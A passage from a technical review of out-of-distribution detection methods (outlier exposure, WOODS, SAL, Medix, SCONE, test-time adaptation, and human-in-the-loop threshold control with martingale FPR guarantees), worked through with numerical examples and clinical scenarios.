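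The method assumes that the outliers contain no ID inputs and that they resemble the OOD inputs the model will receive later. Li and colleagues tested how much the second assumption matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN-597, a collection of small photographs, as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six datasets with new classes. It did not help with MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like photographs.

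Outlier exposure also made the classifier less accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues tested it on images of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Accuracy on these shifted images fell by more than 10 points, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. They attribute this to the network learning to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, which can include a car in fog. They tried only one network, one set of outliers and one value of w, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller with other choices. A hospital that receives scans from several kinds of scanner would still have to check for it.

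### An extra class for unknown inputs

Outlier exposure still represents "unknown" as uncertainty between known classes. The model divides its prediction between classes both for an outlier and for a photograph of a desk that fits "keyboard" and "mouse". An extra output meaning "none of these" can separate the two cases. The photograph could get 50% for each of its two labels and almost nothing for the extra class, while an outlier would get most of its probability in the extra class. The score is then one minus the probability of the extra class.

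A network has to learn the extra "none of these" class from examples. Li and colleagues trained one on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly assigned bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

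The experiment used only two outlier classes, so it probably exaggerates how poorly a large and varied collection would perform. Li and colleagues also measured similarity from the class names, and "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because a mouse is also a computer device. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is a problem for near-OOD detection because the network missed the unknown animals that most resembled a known one, much as a clinic's detector might miss a disease that resembles Alzheimer's.

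### WOODS: learning from the wild mixture

Wild data are a better match because they come from the place where the detector will work. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) treats them as the same mixture that can be used to set a threshold, with an unknown fraction γ of OOD inputs. If a developer uses the whole mixture as outliers, outlier exposure also trains the network to be unsure about ID inputs. With ten classes, w = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, a network that fitted the loss perfectly would give the right class of a clear ID image a probability of 72% instead of nearly 100%. It would still give each class 10% for OOD images, so the signal would be weaker but still present.

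WOODS, the method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose, handles the mixture as a constrained optimisation problem. It trains the network to accept as few wild inputs as possible, subject to two constraints:

- The detector flags at most 5% of the labelled ID inputs.
- The classification loss stays below a fixed limit, set in the experiments at twice the loss of the original classifier.

This works because the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts is

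(1 − γ)·TPR + γ·FPR

If the first constraint holds the TPR at 95%, the detector can accept fewer wild inputs only by lowering the FPR. With γ = 0.1, reducing the FPR from 40% to 10% lowers the share accepted from 89.5% to 86.5%. The method does not require γ to be known, but it does require the ID part of the wild data to have the same distribution as the labelled ID data. Otherwise, the detector can accept fewer wild inputs by flagging ID inputs that look slightly different from the labelled ones.

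A count of accepted inputs has no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces it with a smooth function of the energy score. It then adds a penalty for each violated constraint and increases the penalty if the violation persists.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also give a guarantee for the two-class case. With high probability, the detector's loss on OOD inputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a constant times

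(ε_n + ε_m) / γ

where ε_n and ε_m depend on the numbers of labelled and wild inputs. If they shrink with the square root of those numbers, a γ ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much data. For deep networks they may hardly shrink at all, as the paper acknowledges. It conjectures that training the network to classify at the same time keeps the detector from simply memorising the data.

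When γ is tiny, an improvement in OOD detection on wild data is hard to distinguish from chance. If γ is 0.001, a wild set of 25,000 images contains about 25 OOD images. Lowering the FPR from 40% to 10% then reduces the number of accepted images by only 7 or 8, while the number of ID images below a fixed threshold varies by about 34 between samples.

The experiments did not go that low. The next table shows the FPR@95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a varied collection of random images as the OOD data in both the wild set and the test set.

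| γ in the wild data | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| 0.2 | 65.4% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 45.0% |
| 1.0 | 44.3% | 45.6% |

WOODS has a clear advantage when the wild data contain many ID images but none when every wild image is OOD, so the advantage seems to come from handling the mixture rather than from using outliers better.

### SAL: filtering the wild data first

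Instead of training on the whole mixture, a method can first pick out the inputs that are probably OOD. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call their version SAL, for "separate and learn". It works in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and compute the average gradient of its loss. A gradient records how the weights would have to change to fit an example better.
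2. Compute the gradient for each wild input, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract the average ID gradient.
3. Find the single direction v along which these differences are largest overall.
4. Give each wild input a filtering score, the square of its difference measured along v. Inputs that score above a cut-off become candidate outliers. The cut-off can be one that 95% of labelled ID inputs fall below.
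5. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

Suppose v points along the first axis. An ID input whose difference is (0.2, 0.3) then has a filtering score of 0.04, and an OOD input whose difference is (3, 0.5) has a score of 9. The filter relies on OOD inputs having unusually large gradients, many of which point in a similar direction. Du and colleagues found that one direction worked better than several, but all the OOD images in that test came from a single dataset of textures. A real mixture of unrelated unknown inputs might need more directions.

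The filter makes many errors. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, textures as the OOD data and γ = 0.1, it missed 30% of the OOD images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images. From 1,000 wild images, it would select about 70 OOD images and 33 ID ones. Despite these errors, the final detector's FPR@95 stayed between 5.6% and 5.9% for every γ from 0.05 to 1.

The lower end of that range is still high for many uses. If the filter's error rates at γ = 0.05 also held at γ = 0.01, the filter would select about 6 OOD images and 31 ID images from 1,000 wild images. The detector would then learn mostly to reject unusual ID images, such as scans of people who develop Alzheimer's at forty.

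SAL's guarantee covers both the filter and the final detector. With probability at least 0.9, the share of OOD inputs that the filter misses is at most δ plus terms that shrink as the datasets grow and grow as γ falls. The main error, δ, is zero if the wild data differ enough from the ID data. Du and colleagues measured a difference of 2.49 at γ = 0.5, where the theorem requires about 0.71 if the best achievable ID loss is close to zero. But the theorem also requires datasets whose size grows with the number of parameters in the network. The experiments used 25,000 labelled images and a network with far more parameters than that, so the theorem explains why the filter can work but doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

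Those results were very good when the wild and test OOD images came from the same dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and γ = 0.1, the average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets was 59.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 18.9% for outlier exposure on the wild data, 7.8% for the better of two versions of WOODS, and 1.9% for SAL. Near-OOD inputs were harder to detect. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were ID and the other half OOD, SAL's FPR@95 was 29.7%, even though the wild data contained examples of all the unknown classes.

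*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) replaces SAL's filter with one based on medians. It takes the median of each gradient feature over the wild inputs, which a minority of outliers cannot move very far. The filter then removes the inputs whose absence brings these medians closest to the average ID gradient. Medix had an average FPR@95 of 5.4% on CIFAR-100, against 6.7% for WOODS, but the main comparison leaves out SAL and uses wild data that are half OOD.

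Medix looks less suitable when OOD inputs are rare. Its bound on the share of OOD inputs that the filter misses includes the term

(1 − γ) / (2γ)

which is at least 1 whenever γ is a third or less. A bound of 100% on an error rate says nothing. The practical algorithm also removes inputs in large groups, and the smallest group size in the experiments was 4,000. If a wild set of 25,000 contained 250 OOD inputs, at least 3,750 of the first 4,000 inputs removed would be ID.

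### When the unknown inputs change

All of these methods learn from the OOD inputs in the wild data, so their performance depends on whether later OOD inputs are similar. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this by using random images as the OOD part of the wild data and testing on five other datasets. The table gives the FPR@95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and γ = 0.1. The energy and Mahalanobis distance methods used no wild data.

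| OOD test images | Energy | Mahalanobis | WOODS, same OOD data in the wild | WOODS, different OOD data in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.8% | 57.5% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 79.5% | 21.2% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 35.3% | 91.2% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 39.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 80.6% | 88.8% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
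| Average | 72.1% | 59.6% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

Most of the benefit disappears when the OOD images change. WOODS still improves on its base method, the energy score, for all five datasets, but Mahalanobis distance does better than WOODS on three of them without any wild data. This agrees with what Lee and Kang found for detectors fitted to labelled OOD examples.

SAL did better in a similar test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Its average FPR@95 rose from 0.7% to 7.5%, and that of WOODS from 3.8% to 9.6%. SAL was still sensitive to how the images were prepared. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Du and colleagues put cropped images from Tiny ImageNet in the wild set and tested on resized ones, and the detector misclassified 43% of them as ID.

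Even the results for matching data are somewhat optimistic, because they depend on steps that a hospital with only unlabelled scans could not take. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some known OOD images for validation, and Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's settings to maximise OOD performance.

A hospital could retrain the detector regularly on new wild data, but a new disease would take time to affect the detector. If the disease appeared in one scan in a thousand, the hospital would need about 25,000 new scans to collect 25 examples.

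### SCONE: separating covariate from semantic shift

Real wild data also contain familiar classes that look different, such as cars in fog or scans from a new scanner. WOODS has no category for them. It tries to reject as many wild inputs as it can, and a foggy car is easier to reject than a clear one. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore divide the wild distribution, D_wild, into three parts:

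D_wild = (1 − γ_c − γ_s)·D_id + γ_c·D_covariate + γ_s·D_semantic

SCONE is meant to classify the covariate-shifted part of the wild data correctly and reject the semantically shifted part. It changes one constraint in WOODS, which requires nearly all labelled ID inputs to have an energy score above zero. SCONE requires them to score above some margin, such as 10, but keeps the boundary for wild inputs at zero. If a clear photograph of a car scores 12 and fog lowers the score by 5, the foggy car scores 7 and is still accepted.

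Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Suppose that every shifted input lies within a distance δ of some ID input of the same class, measured in the features, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. The network then classifies every shifted input correctly if all ID inputs are classified correctly and have energy scores above

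log 2 + Lδ/2

With L = 4 and δ = 3, the margin must be at least 6.7. The proposition also states that the detector accepts all these shifted inputs, but this is trivially true. The proof uses a model in which one logit is always the negative of the other, so the energy score is never below log 2, and the detector would accept every input, including those from unknown classes. The proof therefore supports SCONE's claim about classification but not its claim about detection.

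In the main experiment, half of the wild data were CIFAR-10 images with added noise and a tenth were images of house numbers. An ordinary classifier labelled 75.1% of the noisy images correctly. Accuracy on these images fell to 37.6% with outlier exposure on the wild data and to 52.8% with WOODS, but rose to 84.7% with SCONE at a margin of 10. However, SCONE's FPR@95 was 10.9%, compared with 2.1% for WOODS. Increasing the margin to 20 raised SCONE's FPR@95 to 19.0% without improving accuracy.

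The trade-off was similar on a hundred ImageNet classes, where SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3% and the FPR@95 from 10.5% to 27.1%. These accuracy figures include every noisy image, even those the detector would reject, so a system could classify a noisy scan correctly and still send it to a specialist.

SCONE uses distance to distinguish the two kinds of shift, because the wild data have no labels showing which inputs belong to known classes. This is reasonable when the shifts are noise and pictures of house numbers. In a clinic, however, an Alzheimer's scan from an old scanner may be further from the training scans than a scan of an unfamiliar dementia from the usual scanner. The detector would then accept scans of the new disease if the margin were large, and reject scans from the old scanner if it were small. People could provide the missing class information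 by labelling a selection of the wild scans.

### Adapting the model without labels

WOODS, SAL and SCONE train on a stored collection of wild data. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model during deployment, as unlabelled inputs arrive, usually to keep a classifier accurate under covariate shift. According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), most methods update only on inputs with low-entropy (fairly confident) predictions. Many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, so a fairly confident prediction is probably still right. Updating on very uncertain predictions can make the model unstable.

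Unknown classes undermine this reasoning because a model can be confident about them too. Suppose an unknown input has logits (3, 0, 0), which give a maximum softmax probability of 0.91. It could easily pass the entropy check. If an update then raises the logits to (4, 0, 0), the probability rises to 0.96 and the energy score rises from 3.1 to 4.0. The detector is now more likely to accept this input and others like it. Outlier exposure trains the model in the opposite direction, but it uses examples that somebody has chosen as outliers.

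The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) sorts methods for continuous streams into three main groups. Some train on the model's own predictions as if they were labels, some keep a memory of earlier inputs, and some model how the inputs are distributed. In all three groups, an unknown input that the model mistakes for a known class can affect later predictions.

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns which classes tend to follow one another in the input stream and uses this to correct the model's predictions, which improved accuracy by up to 6.35%. The method returns to the original predictions when the order of the inputs is uninformative. This safeguard is sensible for classification, but it does not test whether an input belongs to any known class.

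The terms open-set and open-world test-time adaptation refer to work on streams that also contain unknown classes. Recent examples are *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

Adaptation also makes the threshold λ out of date, because the developer computed it from the old model's scores. Recomputing λ on held-out ID data after each update restores the 95% TPR for those data, but not for the shifted inputs that made adaptation necessary. The FPR also remains unknown.

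## Using human labels to set the threshold

Unlabelled deployment data leave the FPR uncertain because they cannot determine what share of inputs are OOD. Once a specialist has marked a few hundred inputs as OOD, the fraction of them scoring above a given threshold gives a direct estimate of the FPR. Vishwakarma and colleagues use such labels to keep the FPR below a limit α while the detector is running. Their system starts by sending every input to a person, then lowers the threshold as the labels show that the FPR will stay below α. It works with any score g(x) and does not require γ.

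Lin's *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop* described an early version that aimed to keep the FPR at or below 5% with a limited number of human labels. A later workshop paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Out-of-Distribution Detection with False Positive Rate Control*, added a margin for statistical error that holds at all times.

The target is λ*, the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most α. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ID scores centred on 5.5 and OOD scores on −6, λ* is 0.58 when α is 5%.

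### How the threshold moves

The user chooses α, an audit rate p, and δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The threshold starts at its maximum, so the system flags everything. For each new input, the system then does the following:

1. It computes the input's score.
2. If the score is at or below the current threshold, it sends the input to a person, who labels it ID or OOD. If the score is above the threshold, it accepts the input but still sends it to a person with probability p.
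3. It uses all the labels so far to estimate the FPR at each threshold on a fixed grid, and adds a margin ψ to each estimate.
4. It moves the threshold to the lowest grid point where the estimate plus the margin is at most α. If there is no such point, it keeps flagging everything.

Step 2 includes the random checks, or audits, because people who label only flagged inputs cannot see what the system misses. Suppose the threshold is 0.58 and a new disease appears whose scans score around 3. The system would accept most of these scans. Without audits, nobody would label them, so the estimated FPR would hardly change.

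Audits also correct some errors directly, because the system outputs the person's label whenever it has one. With an FPR of 5% and p = 0.2, the system accepts 4% of OOD inputs without human review.

### Correcting for which inputs get labels

People label every flagged input but only a fraction of the accepted ones, so an FPR computed from the raw labels is too low. Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs arrive while the threshold is at λ* and the true FPR is 5%. The system flags 950 of them, and people label them all. It accepts the other 50 and, with p = 0.2, audits about 10 of those. Only about 10 of the 960 labelled OOD inputs scored above the threshold, so the computed FPR is about 1%.

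Vishwakarma and colleagues correct this by giving audited inputs more weight:

estimated FPR(λ) = (1/N) · Σ w_u · 1{g(x_u) > λ}

The sum runs over the inputs that people have labelled OOD, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight w_u is 1 if the system flagged the input on arrival and 1/p if it accepted and then audited it. With p = 0.2, each audited input counts five times, for itself and four similar inputs that nobody checked.

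This removes the selection bias because every OOD input has the same expected weight. A flagged input always has weight 1. An accepted one has weight 1/p with probability p and weight 0 otherwise, so its expected weight is p · (1/p) = 1. The weight depends on the threshold in use when the input arrived, which may differ from both the current threshold and the λ in the formula.

The choice of N is less straightforward. The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires N to count every OOD input that has arrived, but nobody ever sees the accepted ones that escape the audits. In their slides, Vishwakarma and colleagues define N as the number of inputs that a person has confirmed as OOD. That gives 50/960, or 5.2%, in the example. More generally, if f is the FPR at the threshold in use, dividing by the confirmed count multiplies the estimate by about

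1 / (1 − (1 − p)·f)

This error is conservative, and it is small when the FPR is low. At an FPR of 50%, though, the estimate would be about 1.7 times too high.

Yamada and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead. In the example, this sum is 950 + 10 × 5 = 1,000, which gives the correct 5%. The sum estimates how many OOD inputs have arrived, including the unlabelled ones. A ratio of two estimates is not exactly unbiased, but Yamada and colleagues prove that w_u · (1{g(x_u) > λ} − FPR(λ)) averages zero for each input if unlabelled inputs are given weight zero, which is what the margin requires.

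### Why the estimate needs a margin

Even an unbiased estimate can be too low by chance. Suppose people have labelled every input so far and found ten OOD ones. A system without a margin could set the threshold at the highest of those ten scores, where the estimated FPR is zero. But by the same ranking argument as for conformal p-values, the next OOD input has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher, so the FPR is 9% on average. More labels reduce this error but do not remove it, because choosing the lowest threshold that passes tends to select thresholds whose FPR has been underestimated.

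The margin has to hold after every input, because the system resets its threshold each time. A margin with a 5% chance of failing at any single check could easily fail at least once in 100,000 checks.

The labels also depend on one another. If the early OOD inputs happen to have low scores, the system lowers its threshold too far. It then accepts more OOD inputs and labels only a fifth of them, so the early scores affect which labels it collects later. Error bounds that assume independent samples therefore do not apply.

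The proof instead uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The total adds up w_u · 1{g(x_u) > λ} − FPR(λ) over the OOD inputs, with weight zero for those that are not audited. The past determines the current threshold, but the next OOD input has an expected weight of 1 whatever that threshold is, so the next term has an expected value of zero. Martingale bounds require the steps to be limited in size but don't require them to be independent.

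Vishwakarma and colleagues use a martingale version of the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total strays over an unlimited time. The margin is

ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2|Λ|/δ)] ), where c = 1 − β + β/p²

|Λ| is the number of thresholds on the grid, and β is the share of labelled OOD inputs that came from audits. The double logarithm is the cost of covering all times. It is small, because log log N rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as N grows from a thousand to a million. The |Λ| term is the cost of covering all thresholds.

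The factor c accounts for the extra noise from heavily weighted audits. For a threshold with FPR f, it is roughly 1 + f/p, where p is the fraction of accepted inputs that are audited. At an FPR of 5%, c is about 1.25 when 20% of accepted inputs are audited and about 6 when 1% are, so the lower audit rate requires about five times as many OOD labels for the same margin.

One step in the proof needs more justification. The martingale result assumes that the limits on the step sizes are fixed in advance, but the proof uses a limit of 1 or 1/p depending on whether each input turned out to be audited. This does not affect the first usable threshold, because there are no audits before it.

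### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed mixture of D_id and D_ood, and that the scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer. The assumption about tails matters little for the FPR, which depends only on whether scores exceed the threshold. The guarantee also relies on the human labels being correct. With probability at least 1 − δ:

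- The FPR is at most α at every time after a starting point t₀.
- The system finds a usable threshold within a number of inputs of order (1/(γα²)) · log((1/δ) · log(1/α)) + (1/γ²) · log(1/δ).
- The FPR later comes within η of α, so that few ID inputs go to a person unnecessarily. This takes a time of the same form with η in place of α, and it requires the estimated FPR to be within η/2 of α.

The starting point t₀ is when cN reaches 173 · log(8/δ), or about 639 OOD labels if δ = 0.2. With the margin above, this exception is harmless because the system is still flagging everything at that point, so its FPR is zero.

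Because of the α² in the waiting time, a limit five times stricter takes roughly 25 times as long. Yamada and colleagues found a similar ratio on the Gaussian example, using a slightly wider margin than the original experiments: the first usable threshold came after 2,534 inputs with α = 5% and after 66,004 with α = 1%. At the stricter limit, the detector accepted 50% of ID inputs after 100,000 inputs, while the best possible threshold would have accepted 71%. In a clinic that can tolerate very few missed diseases, specialists would therefore have to read nearly every input for a long time.

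### The cost of starting

The experiments do not use the margin from the theorem. They use one with the same form but smaller constants:

ψ = 0.5 · √( (c/N) · [log log(0.75cN) + log(1/δ)] )

The system can first accept inputs when this margin falls to α at a threshold that no labelled OOD input exceeds. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and c = 1, that requires

N ≥ 100 · [log log(0.75N) + 1.61]

The smallest solution is N = 332, which corresponds to 1,660 inputs when γ is 20% and 13,280 when γ is 2.5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues report averages of 1,770 and 14,167. Both averages correspond to about 354 OOD labels, as do their results for 5% and 10%, so the wait depends almost entirely on how many OOD inputs have arrived.

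With the proved constants and a grid of 1,000 thresholds, the same calculation gives

N ≥ 1,200 · [2 log log(1.5N) + 9.21]

and the answer is about 16,600 OOD labels. The theorem also reserves half of δ for other steps, which raises this to about 17,450. At γ = 20%, people would have to label about 83,000 inputs before the system accepted one, and the simulations stop at 100,000. At 2.5%, it would take 664,000. The proof therefore shows that the approach is sound, but it does not cover the version that performed well in the experiments.

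Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the smaller constants by simulating tosses of a fair coin and picking values for which the observed failure rate was below 5%. The simulation seems to have measured the failure rate at each number of tosses, not the chance of at least one failure during a run, so it supports a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

Even so, the smaller margin is very cautious at the start. If a threshold's true FPR were 5%, the chance that none of 332 OOD scores exceeded it would be 0.95³³², or about 1 in 25 million. A fair coin also varies much more than an event that happens 5% of the time. The proved margin is even wider because it does not account for the lower variance of rare events.

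*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) offers two ways to reduce the number of OOD labels needed. Its proof requires the error bound to hold only at the optimal threshold, λ*. The same reasoning works here. The estimated FPR never rises as the threshold rises, so if the system wrongly accepts some threshold below λ*, the estimate at λ* must also be too low by at least the margin. The bound therefore only has to hold at λ*, which removes the |Λ| term and cuts the requirement from 16,600 OOD labels to about 8,100.

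They also replace the margin with a betting game. For each threshold, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the FPR is below α. While people are labelling everything, each OOD label multiplies the wealth by

1 + b · (α − 1{g(x) > λ})

where b is the size of the bet. If the FPR is really α or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system can therefore accept a threshold once the wealth for it and for every higher threshold has reached 1/δ. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the wealth grows by 2.5% for each OOD input that scores below the threshold. It reaches 5, which is 1/δ for δ = 0.2, after 66 labels.

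| Method | OOD labels before the first usable threshold | Total inputs, γ = 20% | Total inputs, γ = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved margin, 1,000 thresholds | 16,600 | 83,000 | 664,000 |
| Proved margin, needed only at λ* | 8,100 | 41,000 | 326,000 |
| Experiments' margin, calculated | 332 | 1,660 | 13,280 |
| Experiments' margin, reported | About 354 | 1,770 | 14,167 |
| Betting with b = 0.5 | 66 | 330 | 2,640 |

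The betting figure applies only to the start, and how fast the threshold falls afterwards depends on the choice of bets. But it suggests that a system could have a proven guarantee without the enormous start-up requirement.

### The cost of running

Human labelling continues after the threshold has settled. In the Gaussian example with γ = 0.2, the system at λ* flags 95% of OOD inputs and 10.9% of ID inputs:

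0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.109 = 0.277

It accepts the other 72.3% and, with p = 0.2, audits a fifth of those, or another 14.5% of all inputs. People therefore label about 42% of all inputs for as long as the system runs. A perfect score would reduce this only to 36%, because people would still label all the OOD inputs and a fifth of the rest.

A specialist would have to read the flagged scans anyway, so the extra work comes from the audits, and a lower audit rate reduces it considerably. The next table compares the calculated share of inputs that people label at λ* with results from Yamada and colleagues over 100,000 inputs. They also updated the score, but in this test the update was a linear function of a single number, so it should not have changed how inputs ranked.

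| Audit rate p | Calculated share labelled at λ* | Labels reported | Final TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 36,235 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 39,257 | 87.4% |
| 20% | 42% | 46,229 | 87.4% |
| 40% | 57% | 59,535 | 87.5% |

The reported totals are a little higher than the calculated shares would give, because people label everything at first and the threshold then approaches λ* from above. Reducing p from 20% to 5% saved about 10,000 labels and lowered TPR by less than one point. But the OOD distribution did not change in these tests. If a new disease produces high scores, audits are the only way to find it, and at p = 5% people see one in twenty of the scans the system accepts.

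Xu and colleagues also let the probability of labelling vary from input to input, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability. A hospital could use this to audit borderline scans more often than high-scoring ones. Every input must still have a probability above zero, and if it is very low for high-scoring scans, the hospital would again take longer to discover a disease that produces high scores.

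Far fewer labels are needed if the user gives up the limit on the FPR. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has physicians review at most 5% of a stream of medical images. It estimates a boundary between low and high scores, asks physicians about images just on the ID side, and uses their answers to adjust later scores. The average FPR@95 across four medical benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 60.3%.

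That is a useful gain for so few labels, but a detector that accepts 60% of unknown diseases is still unsafe by itself. The labels also do not measure the FPR across all scores, because they come only from a chosen band, and unknown diseases that score above it are never labeled.

### Results when nothing changes

Vishwakarma and colleagues ran each simulation ten times with 100,000 inputs, α = 5% and p = 0.2. The 95% rule exceeded the FPR limit, as the earlier calculation implies, and so did the adaptive method without a margin. With the margin, the adaptive method kept the FPR below 5%, and its TPR approached the best possible value.

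A margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent samples, also kept the FPR below 5%, although this margin is not guaranteed to hold at all times simultaneously. With it, the threshold approached λ* more slowly.

The table shows how long the system with the iterated-logarithm margin took to bring its FPR close to the 5% limit. The second column gives the TPR at each FPR, calculated from the Gaussian scores. At λ*, the TPR is 89.1%.

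| FPR reached | TPR at that FPR | Inputs needed, γ = 2.5% | Inputs needed, γ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 82.0% | 37,534 | 6,500 |
| 3.0% | 84.0% | 70,559 | 9,004 |
| 3.5% | 85.6% | 71,089 | 28,943 |
| 4.0% | 87.0% | 93,011 | 40,240 |

Most of the benefit comes early. At γ = 20%, the system reached a TPR of 82% after 6,500 inputs but needed more than 30,000 additional inputs to gain the next five percentage points. These numbers varied a lot between runs, and the standard deviation of the last one was almost as large as the number itself.

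The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. The test used six scores, including energy, ViM and nearest neighbours. The version with the margin kept its average FPR below 5% once the threshold became usable. The TPR it could reach depended on the score, which is a reason to update the score as well as the threshold.

### When the distributions change

Changes to D_id or γ do not affect the FPR, so they do not affect λ* either. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by lowering the mean ID score from 5.5 to 5 halfway through a simulation. The FPR stayed below its limit, and the TPR fell because more ID inputs scored below the threshold.

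A change in D_ood is more serious, because old labels describe inputs that no longer arrive. Suppose the mean OOD score rises from −6 to −5 after 50,000 inputs, as in one of the simulations. After another 50,000, half of the OOD labels still come from the old distribution. A threshold with an estimated FPR of 5% over all these labels has an FPR of about 6.3% on the new inputs. The margin used in the experiments lowers that to about 5.3%, still over the limit.

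The remedy is to use only the most recent OOD labels. A shorter window drops labels from the old distribution sooner, but it also holds fewer labels, so the margin stays wide and the threshold stays further above λ*. The next table shows the effect for the Gaussian example with γ = 0.2, p = 0.2 and the experiments' constants.

| OOD labels in the window | Inputs needed to replace them | Margin | FPR where the threshold settles | TPR |
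|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,500 | 5.2 points | No usable threshold | 0% |
| 1,000 | About 5,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9% | 79% |
| 5,000 | About 25,000 | 1.5 points | 3.5% | 86% |
| 10,000 | About 50,000 | 1.1 points | 3.9% | 87% |

If only 2.5% of inputs are OOD, replacing a window takes eight times as long. A hospital that sees few unknown diseases would have to choose between a threshold that adjusts over months or years and one that sends many more ordinary scans to specialists.

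The theorem does not cover sliding windows, even if nothing changes, because its bound applies to a running total with a fixed start, and a window's start keeps moving. Over a long enough deployment, some window will probably contain an unusually misleading set of labels.

After the OOD inputs change, the FPR can exceed its limit until enough new labels arrive. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe these violations as short, but in their simulations the mean OOD score moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the mean instead jumped from −6 to 1.5, as it might when near-OOD inputs replace far-OOD ones, a threshold near 0.58 would accept more than half of the new OOD inputs. With a window of 5,000 OOD labels, the FPR would stay above 5% for roughly 17,000 inputs.

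On CIFAR-10, the OOD images changed halfway through from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that look more like the training images. The FPR rose above 5% and then came back down, sooner with smaller windows. Yamada and colleagues found no violations when the change went the other way, from near-OOD to far-OOD images, because the old threshold was already stricter than necessary.

A system can also try to detect the change and respond to it. Vishwakarma and colleagues declare a change when the estimated FPR at the previous threshold, minus the margin, exceeds α. As written, this rule can almost never trigger, because the previous threshold passed the test one input earlier, and with a window of 5,000 labels and p = 0.2, one new label can raise the estimate by only about 0.1 points. They did detect changes in their experiments, so they presumably compared the new labels with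 an older threshold.

Even then, the rule would miss moderate changes. With a margin of 1.5 points, the estimated FPR has to exceed 6.5% before the system declares a change, so a rise from 3.5% to 6% would exceed the 5% limit without triggering the rule.

Once the system detects a change, the safest response is to restart by emptying the window and returning the threshold to its maximum. The FPR drops to zero immediately, but so does the TPR, and people label every input until about 350 new OOD inputs have arrived. At γ = 20% this takes fewer than 2,000 inputs, which may be acceptable. In the simulations with restarts, a window of 10,000 labels worked best. A window of 5,000 detected the change sooner but kept the threshold further from λ*, and using all past labels delayed detection. Yamada and colleagues suggest that restarts could extend the guarantee to each stable period between changes,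 but it would not cover the time between a change and its detection.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles drift differently, by labelling a uniform random sample of the inputs in the current window and computing an upper bound on the model's average loss over that window. Because the sample is uniform and the bound covers only inputs that have already arrived, the bound is valid with very few assumptions about how the distribution is changing. It may not hold for later inputs. Measuring the FPR with uniform sampling also takes many labels when OOD inputs are rare. At γ = 2.5%, people would label about 40 inputs for each OOD one they found. Labelling all the flagged inputs finds most OOD inputs with far fewer labels, as long as the score separates OOD from in-distribution inputs well.

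## Using human labels to retrain the score

Vishwakarma and colleagues' system moves the threshold but never changes the score, so the score limits the TPR the system can reach. A system can also use every label as a training example to build a better score.

### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Anomaly detection has used human verdicts this way for about a decade. An analyst looking for intruders on a computer network starts with a ranked list of statistical outliers, most of which are harmless. A password file, for instance, has unusual access patterns for reasons any analyst understands. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why a detector needs to learn which outliers matter.

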